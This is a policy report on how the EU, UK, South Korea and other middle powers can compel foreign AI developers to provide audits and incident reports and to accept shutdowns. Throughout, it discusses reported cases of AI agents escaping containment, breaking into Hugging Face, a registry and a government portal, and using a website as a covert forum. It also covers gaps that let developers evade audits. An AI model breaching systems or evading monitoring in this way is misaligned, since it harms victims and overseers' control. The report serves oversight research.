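Fines have an advantage for dealing with unreleased models because the EU's maximum fine depends on the whole company's turnover. If Australia had a similar law covering incidents like the Medicare breach, it could fine OpenAI, but it could forcibly collect only what OpenAI kept in Australia or was owed by customers there. If the fine were much larger than that, OpenAI might prefer to leave the country.

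## Market-access conditions that demand audits and incident reports

Under a market-access condition, a government lets a developer offer its model in the country only if the developer hands over certain information or changes certain practices. The condition gives developers a reason to comply, because leaving the country to escape a fine would mean losing their customers there. No foreign court has to enforce the condition, because the developer sends the information across the border itself.

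The EU has gone furthest with this approach. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists only the EU and China as having adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also examine a model and order its removal from the European market.

### What developers must do under the AI Act

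Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they built, trained and tested each model. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough that a failure could cause harm across the EU. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
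- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it.

Developers do all of this themselves, and no official has to approve a model before its release. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some outside checks. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety report on each new model and normally let independent evaluators test it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

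The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, which the Act does not. A company that has signed must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Commission has published a reporting template. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report.

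### The Commission's powers, and the one it has used

The Article 55 duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | Several rounds of requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |

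A request under Article 91 must state its purpose and set a deadline. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If a developer does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer if it still does not reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Article 92 comes closer to a compulsory audit than anything in the laws of the other middle powers. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 does not let the office search the developer's premises or question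 its engineers. Canada's Bill C-34, by contrast, would let a regulator summon witnesses.

Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power something like a shutdown order. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can accept binding promises from the developer instead of issuing an order. These orders apply only to the European market.

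The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that it had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how they guard against model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October she described the recipients as developers around the world and said the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

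The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By early October, the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A small team can send many letters, but evaluating even one frontier model takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work.

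### The Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and the company disclosed the breach publicly and to the AI Office. The Commission was already discussing cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). When OpenAI reported the breach, the Commission could not yet have fined it for staying silent.

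OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also filed no report when its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

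OpenAI may simply have concluded that these incidents were not serious enough. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
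- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in may cause none of these harms. Suppose an agent entered a European health ministry's statistics portal, as one did in Australia, but took no personal data and left the portal working. The ministry would want to know, but the developer could argue that the incident fell outside the definition. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary and cannot widen the legal duty.

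Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report later ones. Their warning is plausible partly because the definition of a reportable incident depends on the harm that actually followed, so a dangerous escape that somebody stops in time may not count. A comparison of the EU and Californian rules, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, found that neither regime requires reports of near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The second gap matters because a regulator could learn more from ten minor escapes by the same model than from one expensive accident.

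The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident is serious, usually before anyone else knows about it. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out. The Commission warned the industry in early September to take reporting seriously. Later that month OpenAI disclosed more cases of misbehaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

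### Unreleased models and the research exemption

The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, which raises the question of whether the Act covers models that a developer has not released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, traces the problem to three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its definitions of a provider and of placing a model on the market both depend on a company offering the model in the EU. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties to test a model and report its failures begin only when the developer offers it there.

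Other wording in the Act supports the opposite reading. Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use. The research exemption also does not cover real-world testing, which might include an agent's escape onto another company's servers.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's main training run and all the developer's later work on it as one life cycle. If an escaped model was a new version of one already on sale in Europe, the developer would therefore find it hard to claim that the Act did not apply. The developer could make that claim more easily about an entirely new model, and so might not have to report its escape.

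*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The preamble partly supports this reading. It exempts a developer's own model used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might be essential to that product, and one that broke into a hospital's records would affect people's rights, though perhaps only after it had escaped.

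No court has ruled on these arguments. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. If the narrow reading is right, however, a developer could refuse access to a model until it placed the model on the market, even though an audit is most useful before then. A developer could also avoid the Act's duties for its most capable model by keeping it for its own staff.

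### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission seems ready to test the wider reading. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their incidents. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions to the Commission's request. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to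 monitor.

These requests partly make up for the weak reporting duty. A company can decide that an escape was too minor to report, but if the Commission asks about every escape, leaving one out may be an offence in itself. But the Commission had to learn about some incidents before it knew to ask, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made the main ones public.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would let the Commission rely on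 the duty to assess risks from a model's development without arguing over how serious each incident was.

Virkkunen has called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. The companies might also object that their breaches happened before the Commission's powers began, although the duties were already in force. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's courts will probably have to settle these questions, which could take years.

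The investigations could still produce useful information sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep selling in Europe, so they have reason to answer the Commission's questions even while they dispute its authority. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two members of the European Parliament and others urge EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

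### South Korea and DeepSeek

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has already taken a foreign AI service through suspension, inspection, changes and return. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no Korean office, released a free chatbot that quickly attracted Korean users. On 31 January the regulator asked the company how it handled their data. The regulator also examined the app and found problems with its privacy policy and the data it sent to other companies.

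DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative and admitted that it had given Korean law too little attention. On the regulator's advice, it suspended new downloads from Korean app stores on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open.

The regulator reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. It had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending these prompts, published a privacy policy in Korean, and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The regulator told DeepSeek to ensure that the prompts it had already sent were deleted. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped.

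A criminal evidence request to Beijing would probably have taken much longer and might have produced nothing. DeepSeek had few assets in Korea for the regulator to seize, and it earned little or nothing from its free app. It cooperated anyway, perhaps because several other governments were restricting the app and it wanted to show it could satisfy one of them. In January, however, it had told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italy ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

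The Korean demands were also easy to meet. DeepSeek had to rewrite a policy, add a setting and stop one data flow. The regulator did not ask it to delay or retrain a model, or to let inspectors examine its development. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the suspension did not affect copies that people in Korea had already downloaded.

### American inspectors and China's auditors

The United States once used a market-access condition to obtain a much more intrusive inspection. Since 2002, US law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities cited state secrecy and sovereignty to prevent the board from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Investors could buy shares in Chinese companies even though no one in the United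 States could check the auditors' work.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the US securities regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if foreign authorities kept the board from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. The threat applied to more than 200 Chinese companies, including the online retailer Alibaba.

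In August 2022, China signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers (the auditors' records of their evidence), and interview the staff involved. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had obtained full access, which ended the immediate threat of delisting.

The inspectors reviewed eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven. These would have been hard to find from the companies' published accounts, because the problem was that the auditors had gathered too little evidence.

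An AI regulator would like similar powers to choose what it inspects, see complete records and interview staff. But few middle powers have anything as valuable to withhold as access to American investors. A Chinese company could move its listing to Hong Kong, but it risked a lower share price and a smaller pool of capital. A frontier developer that left a small country would lose only that country's customers.

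The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that an AI company might ignore one country's concerns but would struggle to ignore a bloc's. It adds that Australia has some leverage alone, because AI companies are counting on growth in wealthy markets. DeepSeek's return to Korea supports the claim that one country can have leverage, at least where compliance costs little. For a costly demand, a country might do better by adopting the same conditions as the EU than by writing stricter ones.

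The American law also triggered the trading ban automatically, so officials could not quietly drop the threat during a trade dispute. A middle power could copy the automatic trigger, but a two-year countdown would be far too slow for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times in that period. With a shorter deadline, the regulator would need to have inspectors ready from the start.

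Another difference is that the accounting inspectors had an established profession to inspect. Auditors had already visited the Chinese companies, followed published standards and kept working papers. Independent AI auditors are few and have no comparable common standards. A government that demanded the right to inspect AI audits today would find few of them, so it would have to examine the developer directly. The developer's home government might object for security reasons, as China did, and some trade agreements restrict demands for source code.

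Smaller countries can sometimes benefit from conditions that a larger market imposes, but Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full safety documents only to its European customers, since extra paperwork costs little compared with training. The opposing view is that most safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and developers will not want to maintain a separate version for each market. If the second view is right, Australians may get a safer model because of European rules, but they would still not receive the incident reports, which go to the AI Office.

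### What an auditor can check from outside

Most duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. The open letter to EU leaders asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. An auditor without access to the developer's systems can check some of these claims much better than others.

| The developer's claim | What an outside auditor can check | What depends on the developer's honesty |
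|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | The answers to thousands of test requests | Whether the auditor gets the same model as ordinary customers |
| The model passed its safety tests | The same tests, repeated on the released version | Failed tests that the developer left out |
| Training used less computing power than the legal threshold | Rough estimates from spending, chips and the model's abilities | Records of the actual training runs |
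| The company reported all serious incidents | Victims' logs, researchers' findings and tips from staff | Incidents that no outsider noticed |
| Unreleased models cannot escape | Almost nothing | The test environment, its logs and the engineers' accounts |

An auditor can reduce the risk of being misled by a specially prepared model by opening ordinary accounts under other names and comparing their answers with those of the model it was given. This would reveal a crude substitution. A developer that expected the test could still recognise the auditor's questions, and small differences between answers are weak evidence of substitution because models often answer the same question differently.

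A cryptographic fingerprint provides a stronger check on the weights. The developer can calculate this short code, which changes if anybody alters the weights, and give it to the auditor. The auditor can later ask for a new fingerprint and compare the two. A match shows only that the developer still holds the same file. To learn whether the servers use that file to answer customers, the auditor needs trustworthy hardware in the data centre or an inspector who can go there.

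Both the victim of an incident and the developer can hold evidence of it. The RubyGems researchers exposed activity that OpenAI had not reported, although they had no power to demand its records. But they and OpenAI disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI's internal logs might settle the question, but a regulator that let the company choose which logs to hand over would have to trust its choice.

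An escape that stays within the company's own network may leave no evidence elsewhere, so a regulator is likely to learn of it only if the company or an employee reports it. Huxiu reports that security experts who investigated the Hugging Face breach found that staff had noticed unusual communications between models during tests in May but had allowed training to continue. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public models in May would probably have missed this.

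The AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but EU law can do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco from being fired for using it. The Commission can also fine companies for misleading answers, which gives them another reason to be honest, but it must first find evidence that an answer was false.

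## Duties on local users of foreign models

A government that cannot compel a foreign developer to answer questions can still regulate the local organisations that use its models. Governments supervise banks, hospitals, utilities and cloud resellers, and they run their own departments. They can forbid all of these to use a foreign model unless its developer agrees by contract to provide the customer with audits, logs and incident notices, which the customer must then provide to the regulator.

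### What a hospital can ask for

Suppose a hospital buys an American model through a cloud company and uses it to draft discharge letters. Its regulator could require the contract to let auditors examine the service, oblige the developer to report serious faults within a day, and allow the hospital to leave at short notice. If the developer refuses, the hospital has to find another model or have staff write the letters themselves.

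Duties on local users work best for obtaining logs. The Stored Communications Act lets an American provider release a user's messages with the user's consent. A hospital that uses an American model can therefore get its own prompts and the model's answers without a treaty request, a CLOUD Act agreement or a criminal case. Article 26 of the EU AI Act imposes one such duty, requiring deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

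Shutdown is also simple at this small scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep an emergency means to "pull the plug" on an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The hospital can do this without anyone's permission, but that stops only its own use of the model.

Buyers should ask for these rights before signing. techUK (2026), a trade association, argues that purchasing decisions are among the most important points of control because most organisations buy their AI. A government can set the contract terms for its own departments without passing a law, but it may also need the product badly. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that 18 departments in two British pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of computer code. A department that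 depends on a model to fix its security vulnerabilities will hesitate to cancel the contract over a missing audit clause.

### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain has no general AI law, so ministers have turned to a bill about the security of essential services. It would update 2018 regulations that cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, parts of the internet's infrastructure, online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. According to the government's factsheet, *Summary of the Bill*, the bill would add data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that control large amounts of electricity demand. Twelve regulators oversee compliance, and under the bill they could also designate "critical suppliers", whose failure would disrupt an essential service. The government gives the example of a pathology company that was attacked in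 2024. The attack postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Late in the process, on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against "loss of control", meaning autonomous systems that escape human oversight. He wanted ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks that spread between organisations, and learn from incidents.

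A week later the government tabled a new clause, for debate in the House of Lords on 26 October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest purpose, which is to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. The two descriptions are compatible, since investigators can hardly understand an incident without access to the system that caused it.

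Ministers will settle the details in later regulations, after consulting industry. They could impose a modest duty, such as requiring a water company to record what its AI agents do, or a very large one, such as requiring a developer to open its model to government testers. Smith objects that Parliament would probably get only one real chance to scrutinise such wide powers.

As of June, the government also planned to leave the bill's rules on critical suppliers, incident reports, data centres and emergency directions to secondary legislation, and then to give companies more time to adjust. A hospital is therefore unlikely to have new AI duties for some time after the bill becomes law.

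### Does the bill reach AI companies anywhere?

Smith mainly argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The government talks mainly about protecting hospitals and utilities. It promises in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to work out the measures with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that the duties would fall on British organisations.

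Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill applies to businesses that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. A foreign address would therefore not protect a company. But the bill applies only if the company provides a covered service or supplies somebody who does, and it is uncertain how many AI developers meet that test.

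In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records that they wanted to find out whether the existing definition already included large language models and AI agents. If it did, a regulator could supervise a chatbot like a search engine; otherwise, it would normally have to designate the developer as a critical supplier.

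That second path has a gap because the bill covered only direct suppliers. To close it, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed letting regulators designate companies that supply an essential service "through one or more intermediaries", according to UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*. Many organisations get American models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. If the Leeds hospital did so, its direct supplier would be the cloud company, and the bill would not cover the developer.

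Smith also suggests that a developer could become a critical supplier because an energy company had built something on its open-weight model. That seems implausible, since the energy company may have downloaded the weights from a public website, and the developer may not know the company exists. It would be much easier to regulate the energy company, which runs its own copy of the model and can switch it off.

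Lord Ravensdale wanted to narrow the power further. His amendment would have stopped regulators from designating a supplier merely because it served one operator, and would have made them consider whether the operator could manage the risk by contract. Regulators could still have designated a developer whose model half the health service uses, but not a small company with one hospital as a customer.

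The bill could cover some foreign developers with British customers, but its current provisions would not cover a laboratory that has no British customers. Even with developers the bill covers, Britain would face the usual limits on inspecting offices and collecting fines in California.

The British government has more control over buyers than over foreign vendors. In August it proposed powers that might include banning essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). It had already directed 35 telecoms companies in 2022 to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and it did not need Huawei's agreement. But the telecoms companies had five years to comply, and a government worried about a dangerous model would want its hospitals to stop using it the same day. Some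 peers have called for an emergency "kill switch", a proposal that depends on what servers the country has.

### Incident reports from the user's side

Under the bill, an essential service would have to notify its regulator of a harmful cyber incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The duty would cover incidents that could cause disruption but had not yet done so, such as an attacker hiding inside a hospital's network.

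Peers and MPs disagreed about how much operators should have to report. The bill's definition of an incident includes events "capable of having" an adverse effect, and Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to limit it to events likely to have one. That would spare hospitals some paperwork but exclude many near misses. Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, wanted broader reporting. His amendment, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have made operators report whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if someone had prevented the harm.

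Baroness Harding proposed a final report within a month, including the likely root cause. A hospital could probably identify the cause if it was a flood or a stolen password. If an AI agent deleted patient records, the hospital would know which records were gone and what instructions it had given the agent. Only the developer could check whether the same version had done this to other customers or had shown the fault in training. The hospital would have to ask the developer, and the quality of its report would depend on the answer.

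A regulator that collects such reports from many hospitals can still notice a pattern that no single hospital would see, but it may not be able to share its findings widely. Telecompaper reports that the government also planned to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea, Japan, Brazil and India are outside all of these.

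### How financial regulators supervise foreign suppliers

Banks depend heavily on a few American cloud companies, and their regulators already have the kind of rules that AI regulators are now discussing. The EU's financial supervisors found that failures at third parties caused almost a third of major incidents, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, works partly through banks' contracts with technology companies. If a company supports an important function of a bank, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the company, require the company to help with incidents, and let the bank leave in an orderly way. A bank cannot legally accept a supplier's standard terms if they leave these rights out.

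DORA also lets supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. The UK's critical third parties regime, which took effect the same month as DORA, provides for similar direct oversight.

| | DORA | UK critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates a supplier | The EU's three financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Test | Importance to the financial sector and difficulty of replacing the supplier | Whether a failure could threaten financial stability or confidence |
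| Inspection | Document requests, investigations and visits to premises | Document requests, expert reviews and investigations |
| Local presence | An EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms must stop using the supplier | No subsidiary required |
| If the supplier refuses | Daily penalties for obstruction; as a last resort, supervisors can make banks suspend the service | Public censure, or limits or a ban on serving financial firms |

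The subsidiary rule is stronger than the AI Act's requirement of a local representative because it gives supervisors a company with its own staff and premises to inspect. However, European supervisors may visit a supplier's sites outside the EU, including those in the United States, only if the supplier consents and the foreign authorities do not object.

The penalties are also limited, at up to 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would pay about $1.4 million a day, or $250 million over six months, which is a sixth of its maximum fine under the AI Act. It would probably worry more about regulators making every bank in Europe suspend its service.

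In November 2025 the European authorities designated their first 19 critical suppliers, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It is less clear whether supervisors have since inspected any of their premises. In the UK, the Treasury had designated no suppliers by January 2026, a year after its regime began, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

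Google and Microsoft sell access to frontier models through the cloud businesses on the European list, so supervisors can ask about some AI services. But DORA exists to keep banks running. An inspector could ask whether a bank's fraud checks would keep working if a model went offline or an attacker manipulated it, but would have little basis for asking whether the same model could help somebody make a weapon. For AI agents, these duties overlap with those under several other laws. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists the AI Act, data protection law and two further EU cybersecurity laws.

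### The argument for deployer states

In *Global AI Governance*, published on the Oxford law faculty's blog in December 2024, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer make a broader case for this approach. They distinguish developer states, mainly the United States and China, from deployer states, where businesses adapt existing models for particular uses. They argue that even a small deployer state can enforce its own rules on those businesses.

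The argument is that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but thousands can build a product on one. With that many businesses, no small group can press the regulator for leniency, and a company that obeys the rules has a reason to complain about competitors that do not. A state can also punish a local business without help from abroad. Regulators have a better chance of hiring people who understand how companies use AI than of outbidding frontier developers for their engineers. Many businesses would also welcome rules on developers, because they want safer products and somebody to share the liability.

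All of this depends on competition among deployers, which Hacker and colleagues tell governments to protect. South Korea has given up some of the advantage by treating many businesses that use AI as parties to protect and giving them no deployer's duties.

The argument for placing duties on local users works well for a hiring tool or a medical product. A Brazilian regulator can test such a product in its local setting, fine the company that sells it and take it off the market, and may never need to examine the underlying model. The argument works less well for a consumer chatbot, because the developer is also the deployer. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT through her own account, so there was no Canadian intermediary whose licence the government could threaten.

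Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot deal with every risk from general-purpose models, and that only a few states can enforce their rules abroad. They want deployer states to cooperate on technical standards for developers.

### Small customers and large developers

Deployers are easy to regulate because they are thousands of small companies that cannot band together against the regulator. Being small and divided also makes them weak buyers, so each has to accept more or less what OpenAI or Google offers. A hospital's procurement office has much less to offer developers than the British government, which has itself had to negotiate. The government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, yet Narayan described weeks of work with the developers and the US government to "retain" its access to models before release.

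Smith fears that more regulation will leave Britain waiting longer for new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. The figures show that developers treat markets differently, but they are weaker evidence against AI safety rules in particular, because the UK had no general AI law when companies delayed or withheld releases there.

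Regulation can also help small customers by requiring them all to make the same demand. Under DORA, no European bank may sign a cloud contract without audit rights, so a cloud company cannot play one bank off against another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded with standard contract terms for DORA. Customers can also share the work of an audit, as the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European banks and insurers, did when it audited Google's cloud business. Hospitals could do the same with a model developer if their governments required it. But a country with only a few large hospitals would struggle to get the developer's attention unless it joined with other countries.

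### What the contract leaves out

Better bargaining would not solve every problem, because a customer's contract covers the service it buys. A hospital can reasonably ask how the developer protects patient records, when it will change model versions, and what the agent did on the hospital's computers. The hospital has a much weaker claim to see failed safety tests, training records or an unreleased successor. The developer would object that an audit by one customer could expose trade secrets or weaken security for the others.

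Buying through a cloud company makes this harder. The hospital can hold the cloud company to its promises, but the cloud company may not have the training records either, and its contract with the developer may not let it demand them. With an open-weight model, the hospital may have nobody to hold to a promise.

If the developer breaks a promise in its contract with a hospital, the hospital can usually end the contract and perhaps claim damages, up to any cap it accepted. It cannot make the developer withdraw a dangerous model from other customers. A regulator that ordered every hospital, bank and power company to stop using the model would have a larger effect, but people could still use the chatbot on their phones.

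The approach is weakest when the model that does the harm has no local users. Even if Australia had put an audit clause into every government contract with OpenAI, those contracts would not have covered the unreleased agent that entered the Medicare portal. The contracts could also have required OpenAI to report any incident that affected the government, whichever model was responsible. A large customer could plausibly get that term, but it would not have helped if the agent had come from a developer that Australia did no business with.

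A victim's security duties do not depend on who made the intruder. Under the British bill, a hospital would have to protect its network and report a serious break-in whether the culprit was a criminal, a customer's agent or an escaped experiment. But a victim can only report a break-in it has noticed. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have been of little use in the Medicare case, because the Australian government did not know about the breach until OpenAI told it.

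## Blocking a service, and what a national shutdown leaves running

A government can block an AI service for the whole country, whereas a hospital that switches off a model affects only its own staff and patients. A government's block may stop the service only for local users or, in principle, stop the model everywhere. It can also lead the company to change the model, or the product around it, so that the government lets the service back in.

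Middle powers have cut off local users' access several times, and some have won changes to a product, but none seems to have stopped a frontier model worldwide. The closest case came from a developer's home state. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone.

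### Where a government can block a service

A block puts an obstacle somewhere between the user and the developer's servers. Its position decides who has to obey the government.

| Blocking point | Who must obey | How it works | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own restriction | The developer | Its servers refuse requests from internet addresses in the country | Users who appear to be abroad |
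| Internet providers | Local telecoms companies | They refuse to look up the site's name, or drop traffic to its numerical addresses | Users who send their traffic through another country |
| App stores | Mostly Apple and Google | They remove the app from the country's store | Copies already on people's phones, and the website |
| Payments | Banks and card companies | They refuse to pass money to the developer | Free accounts |

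People usually get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country so that they appear to be there. A developer can make this harder by also checking phone numbers and payment cards, but one that resents the block has little reason to do so.

Governments have the most power over internet providers, which need licences and own equipment in the country. But providers can only block services crudely. Many websites share numerical addresses because they use the same few network companies, so blocking one address may cut off access to a bank's website along with a chatbot's.

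A model may also reach users through other companies' products. Nova AI, a Turkish app, sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). To block a model thoroughly, a government would have to find every reseller or persuade the developer to cut them off.

### Blocks in Italy, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia

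| Case | AI case or analogy | Who carried out the block | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT | AI | OpenAI, after a privacy order | 1–28 April 2023 | OpenAI changed its privacy settings and notices |
| Brazil and X | Analogy (a social network) | Internet providers, on a court's orders | 30 August–8 October 2024 | X named a representative and paid its fines |
| Italy and DeepSeek | AI | DeepSeek withdrew its app, but the website stayed up | From 29 January 2025 | DeepSeek denied that EU privacy law applied |
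| Indonesia and Grok | AI | Internet providers, on the government's orders | 10 January–1 February 2026 | Access returned on conditions |
| Malaysia and Grok | AI | Internet providers, on the regulator's orders | 11–23 January 2026 | Access returned after X added safeguards |

On 30 March 2023 Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI cut off Italian users itself, so the Garante did not need internet providers to block ChatGPT. The company then explained more about its use of personal data, let people object to its use in training, and added an age check, but it did not have to retrain the model. The block still brought results much faster than a fine. The Garante's €15 million fine over ChatGPT came 20 months later, and a court annulled it.

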